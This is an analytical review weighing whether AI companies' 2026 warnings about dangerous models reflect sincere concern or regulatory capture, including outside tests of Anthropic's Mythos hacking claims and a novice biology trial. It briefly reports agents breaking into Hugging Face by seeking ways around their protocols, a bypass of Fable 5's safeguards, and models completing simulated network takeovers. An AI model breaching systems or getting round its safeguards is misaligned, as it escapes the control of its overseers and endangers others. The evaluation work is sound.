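These counts depend heavily on the sample and on judgement. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. Two people labelled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common for 35, before settling their differences by discussion. The list of mechanisms includes playing down harms and hyping technology but not exaggerating danger, so the labellers may have been less alert to it. However, they recorded the arguments as free text, and Birhane and colleagues, who call capture an emergency, had no wish to protect the industry.

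Both studies suggest that companies mostly asked for weaker rules, and talked about growth when they did. But both end before the warnings of 2026, which were much louder.

### The critics of 2026

That September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said that the most advanced models had become dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the companies stood to gain political influence before the US midterm elections and money from their expected share listings. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the reporter that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently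 paused training of its most advanced models.

Matt Stoller, who campaigns against monopolies, made the case more strongly in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), accusing executives of having "engineered a slow-motion panic" while Anthropic prepared to sell shares at a valuation of several trillion dollars. He doubted that the companies had a sustainable business, since they were probably unprofitable and faced competition from cheaper Chinese models. But he acknowledged that the technology was improving and that there had been some dangerous events.

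The evidence for the listing motive is mostly timing, and some of the timing counts against it. Within days of Stoller's essay, Sam Altman said that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public just then. US securities law also requires a company selling shares to the public to describe the serious risks to its business, which gives executives a more ordinary reason to be frank.

Geoff Mulgan, a former strategist in the British government, had already described a seven-part playbook in *The AI distraction machine* (2026). He wrote that technology leaders issue vague statements about existential risk, which draw the attention of journalists and politicians away from facial recognition, targeted advertising and copyright abuse. He also accused them of calling for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private. Wei and colleagues had reported similar conduct by many companies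 two years earlier. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was again drawing attention away from present dangers, such as military AI systems that already kill people.

Ahmadzai (2026) made another version of the diversion charge in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* He argued that when a company says its model "went rogue", people blame the machine and forget the managers who designed the experiment. His example was OpenAI's account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face. He has a point about responsibility, but an assessor also needs to know how the agents behaved. An account that covered only flawed protocols would leave out the finding that the agents looked for a way around them.

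From the opposite political side, David Sacks has accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks is a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, so he speaks as an investor and for an administration that opposes new AI rules. The other critics have commitments too. Stoller wants tougher action against large companies, and Mulgan wants new public institutions to govern AI. Wei and colleagues noted that accusations of capture often come from businesspeople who would gain if others believed them. These interests do not prove the critics wrong, and the same is true of Anthropic and its share listing.

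But the critics cannot all be right. Sacks thinks the companies want burdensome rules, Mulgan thinks they want none, and Stoller thinks they want to write lenient rules for themselves.

### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for many years, answered the critics in October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He distinguished the same three charges and called them all "clearly false". He is not neutral either. He helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, a research group that warns about advanced AI. He also wants safety-minded companies to stay ahead of careless ones, according to the technologist Vitalik Buterin in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026).

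Alexander first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Two of the three researchers known as the godfathers of AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now warn about its dangers. The third, Yann LeCun, is the only one who runs an AI company, and he says he isn't worried.

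Others left good jobs to warn about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions.

The survey is good evidence against the claim that companies invented the fear. It may overstate worry if worried people were more likely to reply, but that is unlikely to account for a majority. It is weaker evidence against the capture charge, because it shows only that some people who warn about AI are sincere, and companies could still use those warnings to shape regulation. Academics also depend on AI companies for funding and computing power, which Wei and colleagues' interviewees named as a route of influence, though that dependence cannot explain the concern of people who gave up company shares.

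The survey also supports only the general concern. Its respondents were judging the future of a whole technology and had not tested whether a particular model could break into a particular kind of network. An assessor could accept every figure in the survey and still doubt Anthropic's account of Mythos, which needs its own evidence. A further complication is that Bengio, one of the independent experts who might confirm the companies' warnings, is also the assessor in both international assessments.

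Alexander also argues that company leaders held these fears before they had companies. Dario Amodei took part in a debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he worried competing developers would neglect safety and hoped they could be made to cooperate. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley says that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

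These records make it very unlikely that Amodei made up his fear for a share listing in 2026. They also show that he favoured cooperation between developers long before he had a lead to protect. But a sincere person can disclose selectively, for instance by publicly discussing only the worries that harm the company least.

Altman's emphasis on the dangers of AI has varied widely. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023 he said that he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. In a September 2024 essay the only drawback he named was disruption to jobs, and two years later he warned about AI at the United Nations. He may have changed his mind each time as the evidence changed, but his listeners cannot tell whether the shifts came from the evidence or from a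 change in what suited OpenAI.

Sincere belief can also lead to the same conduct as self-interest. Buterin points out that a person who thinks AI is dangerous, and trusts their own company more than its rivals, has a reason to build it as fast as possible. A company that only wanted to win would do the same. Amodei's sincerity is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic will slow down when doing so is expensive.

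Alexander's last argument is that these plots would be "incredibly dumb". Most of the technology industry seems to agree. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were more hysterical than valid, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in 2023 that he had never once worried about the technology. If frightening people were a reliable way to sell AI, more executives would do it. The comparison is weaker evidence against regulatory capture, since Nvidia sells chips to all the developers and would lose from rules that shut some of them out. Companies also sometimes adopt foolish strategies, so the argument makes a plot less likely without ruling one out, and its strength depends on how much warnings harm the companies that issue them.

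### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

Part of the diversion charge is that people who hear about extinction stop caring about ordinary harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, which worried them much more in any case.

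This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the charge, but it does not settle Mulgan's version, which concerns journalists and politicians. A survey respondent can worry about two things at once, but a newspaper has limited front-page space and a legislature has limited time. An assessor with a fixed staff and deadline faces the same constraint. A headline experiment cannot show whether company warnings change how such people spend their time.

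A company could also divert attention by what it leaves out of its own documents. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers write about with the harms that have occurred. The researchers used a language model to extract and classify the risks in about 460,000 model cards, collected from Hugging Face as of July 2024. For harms, they used the AI Incident Database, which then held 869 incidents drawn from news reports.

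| Type of risk | Share of risks in model cards | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures and limits of the system | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

Developers wrote far too little about malicious use, especially fraud and manipulation. They were not hiding it behind talk of extinction, since AI pursuing its own goals made up less than 1% of the risks they listed, and most of what they wrote concerned bias and technical failure, which are present harms. Neglect is a likelier explanation, because only 14% of the model cards had any section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had not filled in the template.

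The catalogue covers anyone who uploads a model to Hugging Face, including hobbyists and small firms. It does not cover the system cards of the leading closed developers, whose executives give the warnings that Mulgan and Shoker complain about. Those companies do publish reports of misuse. Shares of mentions are a crude measure, since one serious incident may matter more than a hundred small ones. The study shows that developers' lists are a poor guide to where harm occurs, but it cannot confirm or refute the diversion charge against OpenAI or Anthropic.

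### What the companies lobby for

What companies do is a better test than what they say of whether they stress danger to shape regulation, and AI developers now spend heavily on lobbying. Anthropic almost tripled its federal lobbying spending to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI almost doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of *Financial Times* reporting. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined $3.17 million in the second quarter was a record, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Spending rose again in the third quarter as tougher regulation became more likely, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

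The companies that warn most about AI still don't spend the most on lobbying. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic together had spent in the previous six months. Spending totals also don't show which side a company took. US lobbyists must disclose which issues and bills they worked on, but not whether they wanted a bill to pass. According to Digi.no, the companies aim to limit regulation and to influence the rules on data centres and on the control of advanced models.

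Companies' positions on particular laws are more informative. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have imposed binding safety duties on developers of the largest models, and the governor vetoed it. The year before, Altman had signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI's conduct fits Mulgan's description of public support and private resistance, though someone can fear AI and still think a bill is badly written.

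In 2025 California passed a milder law, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. OpenAI asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, a similar law on safety plans and incident reports. Both companies spoke in favour of it while asking for a federal law.

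The exemptions in these laws count against the simplest capture explanation, that large developers want regulation because it burdens small rivals. SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million, and New York amended its act to use the same threshold. If compliance cost every developer $10 million a year, it would take 20% of revenue at a company with $50 million, 2% at one with $500 million and 0.1% at one with $10 billion. A company that wanted to hurt small rivals would insist that the law cover them, but Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which exempts them from its main duties. The rivals above the threshold include Google and Meta, which can afford compliance more easily than Anthropic can.

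The former congressional staffer's version of capture holds up better under this test. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic already did, so the law added little burden for it while obliging less careful competitors to do the same. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, this is capture only if the rule harms the public. Requiring every large developer to publish its safety plans probably does not, even if it benefits the company that published first.

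Election spending shows how divided the industry is. Earle (2026) reported in the *New York Post* story *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation. That is about 11 times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. Groups linked to Anthropic spent $10 million supporting Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Leading the Future, a group whose backers include Brockman and Andreessen's firm, attacked him, and he lost to another Democrat, Micah Lasher.

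Earle quoted a former diplomat, James Andrew Lewis, who said that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Anthropic's donations are consistent with that motive, but equally consistent with the views Amodei held in 2017. They show that Anthropic was prepared to pay for the rules it asked for, so Mulgan's charge that companies call for regulation and secretly block it fits Anthropic poorly. The charge fits OpenAI better, although its president's donations are not the company's. An assessor who applied the same discount for "industry alarmism" to both companies would overlook their opposing positions on regulation.

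### The export-control directive

The clearest evidence that warnings can hurt the companies that issue them comes from June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it had to switch off both models for everyone, and they stayed offline for 18 days. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public earlier that month, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and Kahn thought the order might deter investors.

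Anthropic said officials told it they had acted after learning of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 ran on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and the safeguards were meant to prevent users from accessing that model's hacking skills. Anthropic believed that the bypass worked only in one narrow case, and that the same technique would elicit similar abilities from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such order.

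Some observers blamed Anthropic's own publicity, which had described the first Mythos model as too dangerous to release broadly. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release," a government will eventually believe you. This reasoning is plausible, because a narrow flaw in a safeguard is alarming only if the model it protects is dangerous, and Anthropic had been saying for months that it was.

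The law may have made Anthropic's statements even more useful to officials. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal authority for the order. That act allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Officials could have cited Anthropic's own bioweapons experiment as grounds for the order, but it is not publicly known whether they did.

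There are other possible explanations for the order. In February Trump had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or extreme caution about national security. The government also tests some advanced models itself, so it may not have needed Anthropic to tell it what Mythos could do. It has not published the order or its reasons for issuing it. Anthropic's warnings probably made the order easier to justify, but the public record does not show that they caused it.

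Even a modest contribution matters for Alexander's last argument. Let g be the chance that warnings win rules the company likes, worth G to it, and h the chance that they bring a restriction on the company itself, costing H. Stressing danger pays as a strategy only if

g × G > h × H

If favourable rules are worth $2 billion to a company and a shutdown costs it $1 billion, stressing danger is profitable only if the rules are more than half as likely as the shutdown. In 2026 the federal government had little interest in the rules and had just shown it was willing to order a shutdown. A purely strategic company should have softened its warnings after June, but Amodei made stronger ones in September. This is evidence that he meant them, although a company that expected a friendlier Congress after the midterms might have done the same.

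Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process based on technical facts, and that this order had not met that standard. A cynic would reply that the company supports this power only when it can predict the result. Most regulated businesses would take the same position as Anthropic, whatever their motives.

### The slowdown calls and Anthropic's delay

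In September Amodei called for developers to slow down, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

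Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this, so an assessor should not read the delay as a sign of an undisclosed danger.

The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026). Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. The small effect is unsurprising, since Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its delay does not stop its rivals.

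Although the delay did little for safety, it hurt Anthropic's competitive position. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks that models can handle grows by about 30% in six weeks, so a model released six weeks late meets noticeably stronger competition. The delay is still weak evidence of care, since a careless company would lose about as much ground by it. It is better evidence that Anthropic was not seeking regulatory capture, because a company trying to burden its rivals would not begin by burdening only itself. A sceptic could answer that a six-week delay is worth accepting for a reputation that might help to get the law passed.

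If the proposed law made every leading American developer wait 90 days at the same stage, each would keep its head start in days, and none could overtake another by rushing. That would suit a company near the front, and it is the best argument for Sacks's charge. However, Chinese developers would not have to wait, and their cheaper models already compete with Anthropic's. If that let them catch up, Anthropic would be giving up part of its lead over them to protect its position at home.

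## What outside tests found after companies warned of dangerous capabilities

Outsiders have since tested Anthropic's best-known warning. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model generally. In the system card, it named the model's hacking skill as the main reason. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It also promised up to $100 million of free use.

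The warning combines three claims: that Mythos Preview is very good at hacking, that it is far ahead of other models, and that releasing it to everyone would be dangerous. Most tests are relevant to only one or two of these claims.

Hacking also involves two skills, finding flaws in software (vulnerabilities) and building working methods of abusing them (exploits). An attacker needs both, but a defender can often fix a flaw without building an exploit. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, found much stronger support for a leap in building exploits than for one in finding flaws.

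### What Anthropic let outsiders check

Anthropic published its technical evidence on the day of the announcement. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, reported thousands of serious flaws but described only a few, because more than 99% were still unfixed. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. For several undisclosed findings they published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Because nobody can later produce a different document with the same hash, a company can't invent a finding afterwards, but it still chooses which findings to hash.

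Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 open-source projects by 22 May. External security firms had reviewed 1,900 and judged 1,726 (90.8%) to be real. If that rate held for the rest, the total would be about 20,900 real flaws. But the firms probably did not review a random sample, and if only half of the remaining candidates were real, the total would be about 12,300. Either total would be remarkable, but quoting 23,019 as a count of flaws would overstate the result.

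The severity ratings are less reliable. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. Of the 27 flaws that later received entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, independent scorers and the software's maintainers agreed with the model's rating on 13, or 48%. They rated 13 others lower and one higher. They agreed with only one of the model's eight critical ratings. Maintainers lowered one flaw from critical to low because an attacker would first need a privileged internal login.

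Maintainers know how people install and protect their software, which a model reading the code may not. The 27 flaws are also a small and unrepresentative group, so the true rate of agreement could be well above 48%. Echo, the software supply-chain company that compiled the comparison, has a commercial interest in how buyers see its field. Still, the comparison suggests Anthropic's early count of critical flaws overstated the danger.

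### Whether the model was as able as Anthropic said

The government tester AISI evaluated Claude Mythos Preview soon after the announcement. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a complete takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

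The simulation was easier than a real attack. It had no security staff and little defensive software, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it began with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial part.

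In May AISI tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. Epoch AI explains that some early outside tests had used a weaker internal version than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. AISI's first result therefore understated the capability of the model in use. Even an independent test can deflate assessed risk if the developer supplies an older version, and readers can't correct for this if they don't know which version was tested.

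Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found similar ability in real software. The often-quoted figure is that Mythos found 271 of the 423 security bugs Firefox fixed in April, or 64%. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives the breakdown:

| Who or what found the bug | Bugs fixed in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in the Firefox 150 release | 271 |
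| People outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the same search system | about 37 |
| Other methods, such as feeding the browser random data | about 37 |

Mythos's full share was therefore about 308 bugs, or 73%. Mozilla rated 180 of the original 271 as high severity. It bases that rating on how the browser crashes and generally doesn't build an exploit to check. A single flaw is usually not enough to take over Firefox. Mozilla's engineers also saw the model repeatedly attempt one kind of attack that an earlier redesign of the browser had blocked.

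Mythos accounts for only part of the increase. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 Firefox security bugs a month throughout 2025, and the number had already reached 60 to 70 in February and March. Mozilla credits better models and its own better methods of directing them, and it had built its search system while using Opus 4.6. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

The result for curl, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices, was much less impressive. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, says the model's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms, and the other was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", though he allowed that the model might do better on other software. He also praised the report's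 clear descriptions of about 20 ordinary bugs, hardly any of which were false alarms.

Other AI tools had prompted 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including a dozen or more for vulnerabilities. A low count from Mythos could therefore mean that it is a weak tool or that little remained to find. Neither the curl scan nor Mozilla's figures include the test needed to tell which, a comparison of Mythos and an older model on the same version of the code with the same budget. The curl result is evidence against expecting Mythos to find serious flaws in all software, but it is weak evidence about software that has been tested less carefully.

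Anthropic's claim about the model's ability holds up well. A government tester with no product to sell and a browser maker with real bugs to fix both found the model very capable. Their evidence doesn't cover attacks on well-defended networks, where Anthropic's wording implied more than anyone had tested.

### How far ahead the model was

Mythos Preview's lead in building exploits varies greatly between tests. The table compares it with Opus 4.6 and with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the public could use.

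| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's first network simulation, earlier Mythos version | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| AISI's first network simulation, newer Mythos version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ExploitBench, full control of the target program | 18 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| ExploitGym, working exploits | 157 of 898 | 120 of 898 | 15 of 898 |

The two companies' models performed similarly on AISI's simulation. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that GPT-5.5 had finished two of ten attempts (AISI later said three) and had beaten Mythos on a range of capture-the-flag exercises. Ten attempts are too few to tell good models apart. If two equally able models finished nine of their 20 attempts between them, one chosen in advance would still lead by six to three or more about 18% of the time.

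*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) shows a much larger gap. It tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Each model received the flaw's location and the official fix, and the browser's normal protections stayed on. Software then checked which of 16 increasingly advanced abilities the model had shown, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker wants. The eight public models could usually trigger a crash, but none showed the most advanced ability under the standard conditions. GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool.

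Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic ran this test on its own models and sent the records to the benchmark's authors, who verified the results. Brumley also works for Bugcrowd, a security company. Anthropic had little room to exaggerate, because the grading was automatic and the authors saw the transcripts. Lee also recognised one of the model's solutions as an approach that he and another expert had considered and dismissed as too complex.

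*ExploitGym* covers a wider range of software, and Mythos produced only 31% more working exploits on it than GPT-5.5 did. The main comparison switched off several standard protections and gave each model two hours. Lee and Brumley object to time limits because the results then depend on the speed of the provider's service as well as the model's ability. On ExploitGym, some models completed about eight times as many steps as others in the same two hours. Switching off protections may also have let GPT-5.5 succeed on targets where they would normally have stopped it. Both explanations for the small gap are plausible, and the published totals don't show how much each contributed.

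Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into an index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. The index includes some scores reported by developers and security companies, so it isn't fully independent. The results support a clear lead for Mythos Preview in building exploits, but one that competitors could close within months.

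Cost narrows the lead further. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, describes tests by XBOW, a company that sells automated attacks on clients' websites to find weaknesses. Anthropic expected to charge about five times as much for Mythos as for an Opus model. Suppose a model at a fifth of the price succeeds 20% of the time on each independent try. For the cost of one Mythos attempt it can make five, and the chance that at least one works is

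1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

Ziegler found that letting GPT-5.5 work for longer was often better value for money. But repeated tries don't help if the cheaper model has almost no chance of success, as with most of the ExploitBench flaws.

XBOW also compared how well models find flaws under equal conditions, which few others have done. With the same tools and number of actions, Mythos missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities in websites than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both could read the sites' source code. Its advantage over GPT-5.5 was smaller when Ziegler compared them by number of actions, but clear when he compared them by the amount of text they produced. But Mythos overstated the practical importance of its findings, which fits the inflated severity ratings. It was also worse than Opus 4.6 at recognising which commands were safe to run on a client's site, with 77.8% accuracy against 81.2%.

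The public argument about finding flaws was mostly about a different experiment, which Fort described in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He took two flaws from Anthropic's announcement and asked eight small, cheap models to analyse the relevant code. All eight spotted a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully recovered a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. Fort argued that the system around a model matters more than the model. He is chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

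Fort claimed less for this result than the many people who cited it as proof that small models could do what Mythos did. He acknowledged that his team had selected the code in advance and often added hints, that the results were an upper limit on what the models would achieve alone, and that nobody had asked the models to build and run an exploit. After a reader's challenge, he also showed the models the repaired FreeBSD code. Of six models he tested three times each, only one recognised every time that the code was safe.

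False alarms matter because most code is safe. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a model flags all ten along with half of the safe ones. That produces 5,005 warnings, of which about one in 500 is real. A model that catches every flaw can therefore be almost useless for searching a large program unless something else filters its warnings.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, removed most of the guidance in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five public models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find a vulnerability, with eight attempts per model for each flaw. None of the 80 attempts produced a complete answer, and only three put the right function first and gave even part of the explanation. The models did better when given only the faulty function, especially on the FreeBSD flaw.

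Semgrep's test is closer to a real search than Fort's, but eight tries is a small sample. A model that finds a flaw once in 20 tries will miss it in all eight about two-thirds of the time, and an attacker can easily make 20. Dividing the code also helps. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings with Public Models* describes a test that used a standard procedure for reviewing code in chunks. Opus 4.6 found the same flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs, though GPT-5.4 missed it every time, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

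AISLE later automated the process of narrowing down which code to examine. Its *System Over Model* describes small models scanning a thousand files in ten minutes, and the company rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw this way. But it had tuned the instructions for that general type of flaw, and it did not report finding the OpenBSD flaw.

All four companies sell systems built around the model, and all four stressed the value of those systems. An assessor should discount that shared conclusion more than the test results, because the companies reported different results despite their similar interests, and several published their prompts or records. The tests show that public models could already find some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, given a well-designed search, but that models differed in how well they handled the harder flaw.

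Discoveries by Anthropic's partners do not settle how much better Mythos is than older models at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But people were also searching much harder, because Anthropic provided free use of Mythos. The older Opus 4.6 had already found 112 Firefox bugs, all of them real, before Mythos was public. Mythos was clearly better at exploiting flaws, but its lead in finding them was probably smaller, though real, and nobody has measured it well.

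### Whether general release would have been dangerous

Nobody could test this claim directly, because Anthropic did not release Mythos. The best evidence for it is how slowly developers fixed the flaws the model found. By 22 May they had fixed 97 of the 1,596 reported to them, according to Help Net Security. An attacker with the same model could have searched the same programs.

Withholding a model protects against only those flaws that attackers could not find or exploit with other tools. If public models would have been enough for half of the unrepaired flaws, withholding Mythos protected against about 47% of all reported flaws, and if they would have been enough for nine in ten, about 9%. The case for withholding it therefore depends on its lead over other models, and weakened as competitors caught up. GPT-5.5 was generally available within weeks, and critics pointed out that no catastrophe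 followed. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but GPT-5.5 was much weaker on ExploitBench, and attacks can take months to prepare or discover.

The risk from Mythos also depends on how many people could have used it. Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic engineers without security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. But users of such models said in Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) that considerable human expertise might still be necessary. Both accounts could be right, since Anthropic's engineers had the support of one of the best-equipped AI companies, and a firm that wants reliable results across its whole network needs more than a single success.

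Anthropic has since widened access in stages, interrupted when the June export-control directive took its newer models offline. On 6 October it opened three levels of access for qualifying security professionals, including access to the newer Mythos 5.1. The staged release fits Anthropic's original statement that it wanted to release such models once it had better safeguards. It would also fit a plan to make an expensive product seem exclusive, so it is weak evidence of the company's motive.

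A general release in April would probably have given attackers a temporary advantage against software that developers had not yet fixed, but how much harm would have followed is unknown. An assessor can place high confidence in Anthropic's claim about ability and moderate confidence in its claim about a lead in exploits, and can treat the predicted damage as a plausible forecast.

### What "cannot rule out" meant in biology

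The companies' warnings about biology in 2025 were more tentative. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections, it said only that it could no longer rule out a dangerous level of ability, and OpenAI was similarly cautious about GPT-5. Neither company had established that its model reached that level. The tests developers had once used to rule out danger had become too easy to settle the question.

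A company can sensibly take precautions long before it thinks a danger is likely. Let p be the probability that a model gives novices serious help, H the harm that precautions would then prevent, and K their cost. Precautions are worthwhile when

p × H > K

Precautions that cost $20 million and would prevent $2 billion of harm if the model helps novices are worth taking once the probability that it does exceeds 1%. A company's decision to announce them therefore shows only that it puts the probability above 1%, whether at 2% or 80%. An assessor who records the announcement as a finding that the model helps novices could inflate the risk many times over, and one who ignores it for lack of proof will deflate the risk if the company had good reasons for concern.

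The reverse mistake is also common. When a test finds no effect, readers may take this as proof that there is none. Whether that is justified depends on how large an effect the test could have detected.

### Trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether AI helps people do laboratory work. Of the 153 novices in the trial, 77 had access to AI models and 76 had only the internet. The main measure, which the researchers chose in advance, was how many completed a series of core virology tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%).

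The trial found no evidence that AI helped novices complete the whole series, but so few people succeeded that the estimate is very imprecise. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. A trial of this size would fail to detect a true doubling more often than not.

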